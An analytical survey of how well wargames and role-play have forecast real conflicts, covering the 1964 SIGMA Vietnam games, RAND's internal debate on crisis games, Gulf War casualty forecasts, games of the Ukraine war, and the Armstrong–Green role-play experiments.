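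The evidence on public opinion is mixed. The final report on SIGMA I-64 says the policy would need "strong backing by US public opinion and Congress", which is a condition for success rather than a prediction of mass protest. Two CIA officers who had played wrote to McCone a week later that the game had "seriously underestimated" the influence of American opinion. Some of the credit given to the game may belong to Johnson's group, which expected escalation to cause political trouble at home. Kempster describes the group's study and the September game as parts of one project, and such accounts make it easy to credit the game with the study's conclusions.

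The games also tested a narrower question than whether bombing could win the war. Schneider and Ganz quote the game director's view that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment", but the remark was about the raids that South Vietnam could then carry out. Mark Moyar, a historian on the panel, objected that the games mostly examined graduated pressure and neglected both an invasion of the North and the intensive bombing that LeMay preferred.

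Schneider is more cautious about prediction than the article's title suggests. Control had to guess how much the Viet Cong could endure and how publics would react, and it happened to guess well. Schneider told the panel that another hundred or two hundred runs might have ended very differently. Agreement between the games is also weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them were built on the same assumptions, such as that the loss of South Vietnam would bring down its neighbours.

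### Why the results did not change policy

McCone and George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks after a game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Lyndon Johnson. McNamara, Bundy and LeMay all attacked the games. LeMay's side complained that the control team had given airpower too little weight, which nobody could refute in 1964 because the team's rulings were guesses.

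A more basic obstacle was that the games offered no attractive alternative. Robert Johnson told Kempster that his own group could not suggest a strategy to prevent a communist victory, and that policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement because they expected it to end in a communist victory too. Like Japan's leaders in 1941, policymakers could believe a gloomy forecast and still go ahead. Even the two CIA officers did not oppose bombing outright, but wanted the government to know what it might lead to.

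Schneider also argues in the podcast that games influence people who have not yet made up their minds. One example is the set of Berlin games that Thomas Schelling ran at Camp David, which officials remembered when they faced a real crisis over the city. By contrast, McNamara already knew what he wanted to do in Vietnam, and the president wanted to put off any decision until after the November election. William Bundy, a senior official and McGeorge's brother, later described that spring's planning as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. Schneider suspects that SIGMA served this purpose by making the military chiefs feel consulted.

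By the following summer the games had little chance of affecting the main decision. The 1965 game opened on 26 July, and President Johnson announced a large troop increase on 28 July, while the game was still running. Its director complained at length in the final report that senior officials had cut their briefing to 30 minutes.

### Levine, Schelling and Jones

In 1964 three RAND researchers, Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones, argued in a series of internal drafts about what crisis games were good for. In 1991 Levine thought the issues still mattered and republished the exchange as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*.

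Levine saw no reason to treat players' decisions in a game as evidence about a real crisis. Levine argued that the scenario is "ersatz history", because it departs from the present in ways that somebody made up, and that the players are "ersatz people", who lack the experience and character of the leaders they represent.

Levine also thought that people would treat the games as evidence anyway. Players who spend days inside one scenario may find it more real than the scenarios they did not play, and so mistake a plausible event for a probable one. Readers who were not there may be misled by a report's wording. If it words a result like a policy conclusion, Levine warned, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read".

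Ball's memo shows how this can happen. A freely adjudicated game cannot show that bombing is ineffective, because the control group decides what the bombing achieves. The error is easy to overlook because Ball was right about Vietnam. An official who liked the result of a game with a more optimistic control group could have used the same reasoning to argue for bombing.

In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, RAND game designers Averch and Lavin (1964) describe three games about European crises, run using procedures designed by Jones, and concede that the games "do not serve predictive purposes". The players felt little of the strain of a real crisis, and no bureaucracy resisted or diluted their orders. Averch and Lavin also found that a game's format could change the pace of escalation and the effect of threats. They defended the games as a source of hypotheses, which researchers would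 have to test by other means.

Schelling defended games as a source of surprises, writing that "there are some things that just cannot be done by a single person." He defined a game as having at least two centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. Misunderstandings can then arise without anyone designing them. Suppose Blue moves its ships back to calm a crisis, and Red concludes that Blue is clearing the area for a missile strike. An analyst who writes both parts knows why the ships moved and may never think of Red's mistake.

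This definition excludes many exercises that people call games. In the first of the three RAND games, two five-person teams each had about an hour to plan, then revealed their plans to each other in a joint discussion before control ruled. The format may have helped specialists work together, but it left much less room for the misunderstandings that interested Schelling.

Schelling also argued that a game can show how obvious something is. Someone who hides a face in a drawing cannot judge how hard it is to find, because they already know where it is, and can find out only by showing the drawing to somebody else. Similarly, an official who designs a limited air strike as a warning is badly placed to judge whether the other side will understand it. Moyar traces the idea of graduated pressure largely to Schelling's own writing on bargaining. It depended on Hanoi reading such warnings correctly,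 but the Red teams did not respond as the theory required.

Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by arguing that a designer could start from today's newspapers, add tomorrow's equipment, and get a reasonable scenario for three or four years ahead. He expected the Arab–Israeli conflict to continue until 1970, and thought that Greece and Turkey would probably still be quarrelling over Cyprus. Both forecasts were right, but a newspaper reader could have made them without a game, and neither was a forecast of what the parties would decide. Jones admitted that he had limited confidence in games, but he knew of no method he trusted more and thought that preparing to refight the last war was worse. Whether he was right to prefer games depends on how accurate the alternatives are, which researchers later tested for role-play in experiments.

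Much of the disagreement disappears if using games to predict behaviour is judged separately from using them to find possibilities. Levine's "ersatz people" are a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a particular leader will do, but they matter far less to someone looking for possibilities, because planners can check an idea on its merits whoever thought of it. Schelling's example of the ships needs only one confused player to be useful, but it doesn't show how likely a real government is to be confused. His argument about obviousness is closer to prediction. He argues that if players miss a signal, real opponents may miss it too, which is true only if players and opponents are alike in this respect.

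Levine's warning about vivid scenarios applies to both uses and to learning, since an idea that a game makes memorable can distract people from others that are just as good. Davison reported that players judged real foreign policy differently after a game, which shows that they had learned something but not that it was true.

### Rubel's test for lessons from games

Rubel took up this problem in 2006. He counts knowledge as valid if it matches reality closely enough to help solve a problem. He calls the knowledge games produce "indicative", meaning that it offers pointers which people must weigh with their own judgement. Games are most useful for problems that nobody understands well enough to calculate, but their results also deserve the least confidence on those problems.

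Some parts of a game are real, however, and lessons from them can be much firmer. In one homeland security exercise, officials from a state emergency agency learned that they had to formally request federal help after a disaster rather than just expect it to arrive, a rule that also applied outside the game. When staff officers in a game pass one another orders about an imaginary battle, they really are communicating, so researchers can study their delays and mistakes directly.

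Rubel's example of an invalid lesson comes from a large Naval War College game in 2000. A small cell of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. Their fast approval let the commanders below them strike first and win a crushing victory. The official report praised the value of rapid command, even though the organisers had built that speed into the game. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the lesson was worthless because the game portrayed national leaders so unrealistically.

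He also rejects giving a result more weight because it turns up in many different games. The same type of ship might sink in two games, for example, once because the umpires were studying its defences and once because they wanted to give the players some reports to handle. Senior experts also tend to attend one game after another and make the same comments each time. This objection applies to the SIGMA series, but not to more recent research that runs a single design many times with new players.

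Rubel worries just as much about organisations that ignore an unwelcome result. He wants people with no stake in the outcome to analyse games, and the people who ran the games to brief leaders directly, before the leaders' staff can soften the findings. President Johnson apparently never got such a briefing on SIGMA.

The soundest lesson from the SIGMA games, by Rubel's standards, was that Blue's plan left it no good move if the bombing failed. Officials could have checked this by asking the planners what they would do in that case, without trusting any of the control team's guesses. Robert Johnson's group had already urged the government to settle that question before the first strike.

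## Professional games compared with the wars they depicted

Historians can compare the SIGMA games with the Vietnam War because the final reports survive. Most professional games leave no public record, and few researchers have compared a range of them with later wars. The History of Wargaming Project, which finds and republishes old military games, published one such comparison in 2020. It mainly examined the games' rules, so it tests the designers' beliefs about war more than the players' decisions.

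### Errors in the rules

The study covered a sample of declassified games, starting with the British War Office's rules of 1896. It also used two commercial games about Ukraine, because current professional games are usually secret. The author chose the examples by hand, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how common each kind is.

Under the 1896 rules, a frontal cavalry charge against artillery would bring heavy losses but "should not be considered impracticable". Britain's Light Brigade had reached the Russian guns in such a charge in 1854, but gained nothing and retreated with heavy losses. The rules also let cavalry attacks on infantry succeed, though such attacks almost always proved a serious mistake in the opening battles of the First World War.

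Wargame rules from the Cold War differed widely. One study compared several sets from 1976 to 1984 that seemed to describe the same weapons in the same situation. The probability that one tank would hit another ranged from 6% to 96%, and for an anti-tank missile it ranged from 26% to 83%. At most one figure in each range can be right, but the study did not check them against combat. It does cite research suggesting that soldiers hit their targets about a tenth as often in a realistic exercise as on a firing range, and about a tenth as often in battle as in the exercise. By that rule of thumb, a weapon that hits 60% of the time on the range would hit 0.6% of the time in battle.

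The author found another error by playing a hobby game in which armies need trucks to bring up fuel and ammunition. A Soviet tank division had about 1,500 supply vehicles in 1980 but only 250 before 1973. The author calculates that until the mid-1970s a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had fought back, and found no game from that period that covered the problem. The calculation is plausible, but the invasion never happened, so it can only be compared with older calculations.

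One of the commercial games, from 2003, had Russia sending perhaps 150,000 troops into Ukraine and NATO immediately sending a matching force. The study called this completely wrong because the fighting that began in 2014 was much smaller. Two years after the study appeared, Russia invaded with at least that many troops, although NATO sent none. The designer had given no date, so whether the Russian half of the forecast counts as correct depends on when someone checks it.

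The author concludes that professional games have more often than not misjudged much about future wars, but a hand-picked sample cannot support so strong a claim. The author still considers games invaluable, because designing one forces people to work out how the parts of a conflict fit together, and players practise making decisions and seeing the opponent's side. Some of these benefits depend on accuracy, though. In one computer trainer the author examined, a brigade of 3,000 responds to orders as quickly as a platoon of 30, and officers who practise on it may expect the same of a real brigade.

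### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and Pentagon officials wanted a game of the crisis the same day. Their computerised games took too long to set up. According to StrategyPage's *If You Can Predict The Past, You Can Predict The Future* (2009), they turned to *Gulf Strike*, a board game that hobby shops sold for under 50 dollars. According to Murphy, analysts played it repeatedly that month at the consultancy Booz Allen for Andy Marshall of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

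StrategyPage's *Managing Time And History* (2018) claims that *Gulf Strike* predicted the war in detail and that another commercial game, *Arabian Nightmare*, predicted even more, including the low American casualties, but it gives no figures or records of play. StrategyPage is also an interested party, since its editor, James Dunnigan, also edited *Arabian Nightmare* (Schlesinger, *Prediction and Hindsight in Game Design*, 1991). The claim about *Arabian Nightmare* can still be tested because the game went on sale before the war. A researcher could play the original version 50 times and count the losses.

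The casualty forecasts are much better documented. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects most of those below. Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020) is the source for the actual losses and for the forecast by Trevor Dupuy, the retired colonel who founded the institute. Barry Posen and John Mearsheimer are political scientists, and Joshua Epstein is a military analyst.

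| Forecast | Method | US killed and wounded | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, as reported in September 1990 | Reportedly computer models | 20,000–30,000 | Not given |
| Posen, November | Loss rates from 1944, 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 at the low end |
| Epstein, December | Combat model | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Central Command medical staff, December | Not given | 20,000 | 7,000 |
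| Dupuy, before the war | Combat model built on past battles | 3,337 | Not given |
| Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Judgement of the two armies | Not given | Under 1,000 |
| Army personnel planners, February | Not given | 20,000 in five days | Not given |
| **Actual** | | **519** | **102** |

Computer models of ground warfare were right about who would win the Gulf War but badly wrong about casualties. In late December, Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that the models supported the government's promise of an overwhelming victory. Some of the early casualty forecasts can't be scored, because they probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force, and President George H. W. Bush approved a flanking attack instead, partly out of concern about casualties. The February forecast can be scored, because the planners made it after the change of plan, and it was almost 40 times too high.

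The Army's planning manual shows how such a figure could arise. It listed daily battle losses as a percentage of a unit's strength, based mainly on data from the First World War and the Korean War. For a division attacking a fortified zone, the figure was 6.3% on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. A division of 15,000 would lose 945 soldiers on the first day and 480 on each of the next four, or 2,865 in all. Seven such divisions would lose about 20,000, though the planners may have calculated their figure differently. The table did not account for how well or how willingly the enemy would fight.

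Many Iraqi soldiers surrendered. Computers could calculate whether a stealth aircraft would evade Iraqi radar but not whether Iraqi troops would stand firm, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001). General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, reportedly ran hundreds of computer simulations between August and January, but repeated runs could not supply a factor that the model left out. RAND's Davis and Blumenthal (1991) had already called the Pentagon's approach to combat models and wargames "fatally flawed" in a paper first written in March 1990, before the war.

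Anderson argues that the Army should have used a method like Dupuy's, which drew on a database of 752 engagements and was meant to measure human factors such as leadership. Dupuy's forecast was much closer than the Army's, though still more than six times too high. But Anderson compares only these two. Mearsheimer, who used no numerical model, expected the coalition to win in a week or less with fewer than 1,000 Americans killed, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. Mearsheimer's upper limits were easier to get right than a single number, and one war can't show which method is better in general, but it does show that careful judgment without a numerical model could beat the models.

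### The war in Ukraine

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day game of the invasion. Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022), in *The Wargame Before the War*, compared the game with the first five days of fighting. They had run it and played the two sides themselves.

The player commanding Russia made several of the same choices that Russia later made. One force passed north of Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, while another approached it, and troops from Crimea advanced quickly in the south. The player also held back much of Russia's firepower in the hope of a quick surrender, which surprised many Western observers when Russia did it in the war. The number of air and missile strikes in the first 24 hours was almost the same in the game and the war.

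The game got much of Russia's ground plan right, but it was wrong about the outcome in the air. Russian strikes in the game had all but destroyed the Ukrainian air force by the third day, but on the fifth day of the real war it was still flying more than 30 missions a day. The organisers attribute the difference to their player aiming every strike at aircraft and air defences, while Russia spread its strikes over many kinds of target.

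Their scoring was generous in places. They wrote that almost everything in the war so far had happened in the game or been "discussed at length among the players", but players can discuss many things over four days that never happen. They also counted Ukraine's retreat from the eastern front as a match, citing early reports of units suffering heavy losses as they withdrew. In the game, most of these forces fell back to the Dnieper river, whereas the real army kept fighting for the eastern Donbas region for months.

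The game also took the invasion itself as given. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what analysts wrote beforehand, found that many experts wrongly thought a large-scale invasion unlikely because it would do Russia so much harm.

The same team kept playing as the war entered its second month, with each turn now covering three months. Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022) describes the results. The organisers had expected Russia to occupy the whole country and had planned to study the resistance that followed. During play they correctly concluded that Russia lacked the strength to occupy it all. But they forecast twelve months of stalemate, with Ukraine unable to retake lost territory, and Ukraine recaptured much of the Kharkiv region in September 2022 and the city of Kherson in November. By the end of 2023 senior Ukrainian officers were calling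 the war a stalemate, so the forecast described the second year better than the first.

The player acting as Vladimir Putin did worse. The generals on the Russian team advised concentrating on the east, but "Putin" overruled them and attacked the port of Odesa. In reality, Russia had just announced a shift to the east. The players probably had a fair idea of Putin's priorities, but they could not predict his orders from them.

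American, British and Ukrainian officers also used games to plan real attacks. In the summer of 2022, one game suggested that a broad offensive across southern Ukraine would fail, according to the *New York Times* report *The Critical Moment Behind Ukraine’s Rapid Advance*. The Ukrainians replaced it with two attacks, one near Kherson and one near Kharkiv. The Ukrainian broadcaster Espreso reports that officials from the three countries gamed the new plan and agreed it would work. By mid-September, Russian forces near Kharkiv had largely given up their gains, according to an official American account carried by the 315th Airlift Wing. This was a success for the second game, but the first game's forecast was never tested because the Ukrainians had abandoned the original plan.

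The games before Ukraine's 2023 offensive have a much worse reputation. *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine*, a *Washington Post* investigation reposted by New Kontinent, reports that the three countries held eight games and concluded that in the best case Ukrainian troops could reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days and cut off Russian forces in the south. After 100 days Ukraine had advanced about 20 kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed* (2023).

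This was less of a test than it seems. The 60 to 90 days was a best case, and Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* relays the objection that Ukraine never adopted the plan the games had produced. The Americans wanted one concentrated attack in mid-April, but Ukraine attacked in three directions from June, which gave Russia more time to lay mines. Still, American officers had been confident that an armoured frontal attack was feasible, but the Ukrainian defence minister said Russia was destroying his vehicles at every attempt. American intelligence agencies had given the offensive only a 50-50 chance of success, so again the people running the games did not have the best forecast.

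The 2023 games correctly anticipated heavy losses, but American and British officials expected Ukraine to accept those losses and press on at full scale, according to *Washington Post* reporting quoted in Gulf Insider's *US Intelligence Deems Ukraine’s Counteroffensive A Failure*. Instead, Ukrainian commanders switched to small advances on foot. The physical outcome was forecast better than the decision, the reverse of the February 2022 game.

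### Where the errors came from

Each source of error needs a different remedy. For example, better intelligence can correct a game's estimate of a weapon's range, but it won't help a player think like Putin.

| Source of error | In the game | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and force data | The Newport rules of 1936 lacked Japan's long-range torpedo | It hit American cruisers, and until 1943 the US Navy blamed submarines |
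| Adjudication rules | The US Army's table set losses by type of operation, whoever the enemy was | American losses in 1991 were a small fraction of the forecast |
| Morale and competence | RAND's games of a Russian attack on the Baltic states assumed capable Russian forces | In Ukraine, Russian troops were worse trained and equipped than expected |
| Players' decisions | In spring 2022 "Putin" chose Odesa | Russia concentrated on the east |

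In the Baltic wargames of 2014 and 2015, Russian forces reached the Estonian or Latvian capital in under 60 hours (Shlapak and Johnson 2016, *Rethinking Russia's Threat to NATO*). Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, compare the games with the invasion and question whether Russia could sustain a dash to the Baltic capitals, because its supply problems appeared so early in Ukraine. But Russia had expected Ukraine to collapse and prepared badly for a long fight, whereas the games assumed it would prepare more seriously to fight NATO. The war in Ukraine therefore tests the games' assumptions about Russian forces, but not the 60-hour forecast.

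The Army's loss table was a faulty rule because it ignored morale, but many errors have more than one possible source. In the February 2022 game, the air war may have been inaccurate because the player chose different targets from Russia's, or because the rulings made Russian missiles and pilots too effective. The organisers could test this by replaying the first three days with the targets Russia actually struck. If the Ukrainian air force still disappeared, the rulings would be at fault.

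The people involved may also disagree about the source of the error. The Spokesman-Review reported that after the 2023 offensive, American officers said Ukrainian troops had failed to scout the minefields properly, while Ukrainian officials said the Americans did not understand how drones had changed the battlefield. Both may be partly right, since the army could have performed poorly and the planners could also have misunderstood the weapons.

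### Limits of the comparisons

Scenario assumptions can easily be mistaken for forecasts. Halstead describes a British game from 1905 in which Germany invaded Belgium. The organisers had written the invasion into the scenario before anyone played, yet the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook credits the game with anticipating Germany's plan. The organisers also assumed that the invasion would come several months into a war, with a fairly small force, whereas in 1914 Germany invaded in the first days with a far larger one. Halstead cites a historian who thinks the game helped to fix their assumptions in British planning for years.

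Secrecy makes the selection problem in famous cases worse. The organisers of the February 2022 game could publish within a week of the invasion because the game was a teaching exercise. Nobody outside government knows how many classified games depicted the same invasion, or how many of those had Kyiv falling in three days. Even a complete set of games about Ukraine would cover only one war, and if they all relied on the same overestimate of the Russian army, they would all be wrong for the same reason.

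In the slides *Can we wargame our way out of war with Russia?*, Zwarts (2026), a NATO wargaming officer, reports on matrix games from the first three months of the invasion. In matrix games, players argue for what should happen next. The games predicted Russian decisions correctly 23%, 55% or 75% of the time, and Zwarts says the right players were not senior experts. The slides leave out how many options the players had, who scored the answers and how well another method would have done. Without the number of options, readers cannot work out how often guessing would have been right, so even the 75% is hard to interpret.

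## Experiments that tested role-play on real conflicts

J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, have tested role-play against other forecasting methods. They took real conflicts, disguised most of them, and had students act as the parties. They compared how often role-play and unaided judgement matched the real decision, using fixed lists of options so that they knew how often random guessing would be right.

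### The Philco plan from start to finish

In 1961 the Philco Corporation, an American home appliance maker, was short of cash and wanted to sell its products through supermarkets. Customers who bought an appliance on instalments would bring in their grocery receipts each month, and 5.5% of the total would come off their next payment. Philco would bear the whole discount for customers who spent less than $50, but for those who spent more than $120 it would pay 2.5% and the supermarket 3%. A customer who spent $150 on groceries would therefore save $8.25, of which the supermarket would pay $4.50. The supermarket would also give up floor space, and in return it could hope to win shoppers from its competitors, but nobody had tried the plan.

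Armstrong took the facts from a book of marketing case histories and renamed the company "Ace". *Predicting the Outcome of Marketing Negotiations* (Armstrong and Hutcherson, 1989) contains the full briefing. Players could decide that the supermarket chain would accept the plan as a long-term agreement, use it as a short-term promotion, or reject it.

The sessions worked like the Tern Bank role-play, with two students playing Philco's managers and two playing the supermarket's. Each pair prepared for about 20 minutes, then met the other pair at a conference table. The experimenter told them the table was at the supermarket chain's headquarters. In the 1989 study, the students were told to act as they themselves would in that position.

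Other pairs of students used unaided judgement. They read the briefing, talked it over and chose the decision they thought the real supermarket chain had made. They could take as long as they liked and use any method, but none tried role-play or any other formal technique.

The real supermarkets accepted the plan, so nine of the 12 forecasts from role-play were right, compared with one of the 37 from unaided judgement. Other appliance makers soon copied the plan, and it turned out badly for everyone. Armstrong suspects that experts are better at working out what should happen than what will happen. The pairs who only read about Philco may have rejected the plan because it was a bad idea.

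The 12 forecasts came from about six negotiations, because the researchers counted both pairs in each negotiation separately. Armstrong and Hutcherson acknowledge that this overstates the sample size. They added one Philco negotiation in 1988, and their totals imply that one pair reported a long-term agreement and the other did not. The 75% is therefore a rough estimate, but even four or five right out of six would be far better than one in 37.

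### Results from nine conflicts

Green's interest in role-play came partly from Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Its executives had role-played the managers of competing generators, but they ignored the result because the players' behaviour was so different from what they thought sensible. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened, though this is only one person's recollection. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared role-play with unaided judgement and with forecasts by game theorists.

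Green used six conflicts, four of them from Armstrong's earlier work: the Philco plan, a sit-in by Dutch artists who wanted government support, a pay dispute in American professional football, and a drug company's response to a safety warning. Green added two. In the first, ten students played the policy committee of a British steel company that had to decide whether to buy one new plant, two or none. In the second, a nurses' strike, two players represented each side and had to accept a mediator's help if they could not agree within 30 minutes.

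Three years later, Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped the drug case and added three conflicts:

- An employee of a New Zealand students' association disputed the pay grade for her job.
- The American telephone company Alltel tried to take over a smaller one, CenturyTel, in 2001.
- Iraq and Syria came close to war in 1975 when Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq.

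The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision, with the number of forecasts in brackets. Some figures for the older conflicts changed between the two papers because Green added forecasts by novices and made small corrections to the scoring.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement, 2002 | Unaided judgement, 2005 | Game theorists, 2002 | Game theorists, 2005 | Role-play |
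|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists | 17 | 5 (39) | 5 (60) | 6 (18) | 6 (17) | 29 (14) |
| Philco plan | 33 | 5 (42) | 15 (68) | 31 (13) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Football pay | 25 | 27 (15) | 13 (38) | 29 (17) | 29 (17) | 60 (10) |
| Steel plants | 33 | 29 (21) | 35 (43) | 22 (18) | 22 (18) | 59 (17) |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 (22) | 64 (45) | 50 (14) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| Panalba drug | 20 | 34 (68) | – | 84 (19) | – | 76 (83) |
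| Telephone takeover | 25 | – | 29 (34) | – | 0 (7) | 40 (10) |
| Pay grade | 25 | – | 35 (31) | – | 43 (7) | 60 (10) |
| Euphrates water | 33 | – | 51 (35) | – | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| **Average of the six in 2002** | **27** | **28** | – | **37** | – | **64** |
| **Average of the eight in 2005** | **28** | – | **31** | – | **31** | **62** |

In the 2005 set, role-play did better than chance, unaided judgement and the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If each conflict were a coin toss between role-play and the game theorists, role-play would win all eight about once in 256 times.

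Most people did not expect this result. Green and Armstrong told 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, business school alumni and mediators, that picking at random would be 28% accurate, and asked them to guess the accuracy of each method. The median guesses were 30% for novices using unaided judgement, 40% for role-play by novices and 50% for game theorists.

Experts who simply read the briefings did little better than novices, according to Green, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. The most accurate method after role-play was the systematic use of similar past conflicts. In Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), experts who used this method were right in 45% of their forecasts, compared with 62% for simulated interaction. Role-play therefore beat the best alternative tested by about 17 percentage points,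 a little over half its lead over unaided judgement.

### Why Green dropped the Panalba case

Panalba was a drug made by the American company Upjohn. In Armstrong's briefing, which exaggerates some details of the real case, the US drug regulator recommends taking Panalba off the market because a panel of medical scientists has unanimously found against it. Seven students played each Upjohn board and had 45 minutes to choose one of five responses, ranging from recalling the drug at once to marketing it as hard as possible while fighting a ban in the courts and in politics. Armstrong ran the role-play with 83 boards in 12 countries. None withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to fight a ban, as Upjohn had.

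In Panalba, nobody played the regulator or the patients, so the players never dealt with an opponent. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, therefore left Panalba out and proposed the name "simulated interactions" for the remaining cases. Green also left Panalba out and used the same name.

The distinction between conflicts with and without interaction is reasonable, and Armstrong's 2001 chapter had already listed Panalba separately as a case without it. But Armstrong excluded Panalba from the comparison after seeing the results, and it was the only conflict in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players. Without it, the game theorists' average accuracy in the 2002 study falls from 37% to 28%, while role-play's falls only from 64% to 61%.

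Adding Panalba back to the eight conflicts of 2005 gives averages of 63% for role-play, 37% for game theorists and 31% for unaided judgement. Role-play still has a large lead, but the finding that game theorists did no better than novices depends on leaving Panalba out. Green suggests that game theorists may do well when decision-makers act out of calculated self-interest, as Upjohn's board did, and less well when the parties meet face to face and have a continuing relationship.

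### Combining the sessions

The 62% score is the average for individual forecasts. Someone who runs ten sessions can instead use the most common decision as the forecast. By this rule, role-play was right in seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists were right in three.

Combining sessions works because errors in different directions tend to cancel out. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each session has a 60% chance of reaching the right one, independently of the others. The majority of eleven sessions is right if at least six are. The probability of this is the sum of C(11, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ for *k* from 6 to 11, or about 75%, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sessions out of eleven. With 51 sessions, the probability is about 93%.

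When a role-play has more than two possible decisions, the correct one can be the most common without occurring in most sessions. In the telephone takeover, only four of the ten sessions reached the real decision, but no other decision was as common. The success was narrow, because a different decision in one session could have produced a tie or a wrong forecast.

Combining sessions makes a forecast less likely to be right when the sessions favour a wrong answer. The Dutch artists had occupied a room in Amsterdam's Rijksmuseum, and the government gave in to their demands. Only four of the 14 role-play forecasts (29%) matched this outcome, and the most common choice was a similar settlement that Green did not count as correct. More sessions would probably have made that answer look more certain. On a question with two answers, if each session is right 29% of the time, the majority of eleven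 sessions is right about 7% of the time. The forecaster can't tell from the sessions alone whether they favour the right answer.

Although role-play failed in the artists' case, its forecasts would still have been useful. Thirteen of the 14 were either the real decision or close to it, so an official who saw them would have expected large concessions. Green asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Role-play averaged 6.6 and the game theorists 4.3, while picking at random would have scored 4.1. The raters often disagreed, but the methods ranked in the same order as they did for accuracy.

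Role-play can also be useful when its most likely forecast is wrong. Armstrong was one of the editors in a real negotiation with a publisher over a journal's royalties, and confidently expected an agreement. The talks failed, which was costly for both sides. When students later role-played the case, 42% of the forecasts were for no agreement, compared with 12% from unaided judgement. Some kind of agreement was still the most likely forecast, but a 42% risk of failure might have persuaded the editors to prepare for one. Green did not include this case among the eight. Including it would lower role-play's average only from 62% to 60%.

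Repeating a role-play takes fairly little extra work once someone has written the briefing. Green estimates that the briefing takes an expert about 40 hours and that ten role-plays with six students each add the equivalent of ten more. Asking ten students for unaided forecasts instead would bring the total to about 42 hours, so role-play takes roughly a fifth more.

### How long was the football strike?

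The football case is especially valuable because Armstrong ran the role-plays and published the forecast before the players went on strike in 1982, but its score is the least reliable of the cases.

Armstrong's chapter describes three options and reports that 60% of the role-plays led to a strike. Green's version has four options: a long strike that cancels at least half of the regular season's games, a medium strike that affects fewer than half, a short strike before the season starts, and no strike. Green also reports 60% for role-play, but counts only a long strike as correct.

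The strike cut each team's season from 16 games to nine, a loss of 44%, so the correct answer under Green's definitions was a medium strike. Green wrote in the summary for the raters that the players were on strike "for most of the regular season", which may explain the mistake.

The change does not affect the game theorists' score. About 88% of them forecast a strike, split evenly among the three lengths, so 29% were right whether the correct answer is a long or a medium strike. Role-play's score is harder to correct. If the 60% includes strikes of every length, as Armstrong's account suggests, it should be compared with the 88% of game theorists who forecast a strike, and the game theorists did better.

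Role-play was still more accurate overall despite this problem. Counting a strike of any length as correct raises the game theorists' average over the eight conflicts from 31% to 38%, still far below role-play's 62%. If, in the worst case, none of the ten role-play forecasts was for a medium strike, role-play's average would fall to 54%, and the combined forecasts would be right for six of the eight conflicts instead of seven.

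### Did the choice of conflicts favour role-play?

The experiments covered only eight conflicts, all chosen by the researchers. Armstrong and Hutcherson concede that they picked situations they found interesting, perhaps because the endings were strange. This selection probably made unaided judgement look worse in some cases, since novices scored well below chance on the artists, the Philco plan and the football dispute.

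Green tested for a related bias by checking whether role-play's advantage came mainly from the conflicts that game theorists found hard. For each conflict, he calculated the percentage by which role-play reduced the game theorists' error rate. On the Philco plan, for example, game theorists were wrong 77% of the time and role-players 25%, a reduction of about 68%. The reduction averaged 49% for the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest and 45% for the four hardest, so difficulty made little difference.

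A more direct check is to leave out the three conflicts on which novices did worse than chance. On the remaining five, role-play averages 66% and unaided judgement 43%, so the gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to 23. Surprising endings may therefore have exaggerated role-play's advantage, but they don't account for most of it.

Forecasts made before the outcome would avoid the problem, but there are very few. Armstrong and Hutcherson report two such studies, in which role-play averaged 80% and unaided judgement 14%. These averages give the two studies equal weight, although the football study supplied ten of the 11 role-play groups and 15 of the 16 groups using unaided judgement, leaving one group of each kind in the other study.

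Since 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia have held mock political conventions, acting out how the party out of power chooses its presidential candidate, usually two or three months before the real convention. By 1984 they had picked the right candidate 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests with opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times. Armstrong concludes that role-play had no advantage over the polls here and suggests that it works best when only a few parties interact, because it can't easily reproduce a convention with dozens of factions.

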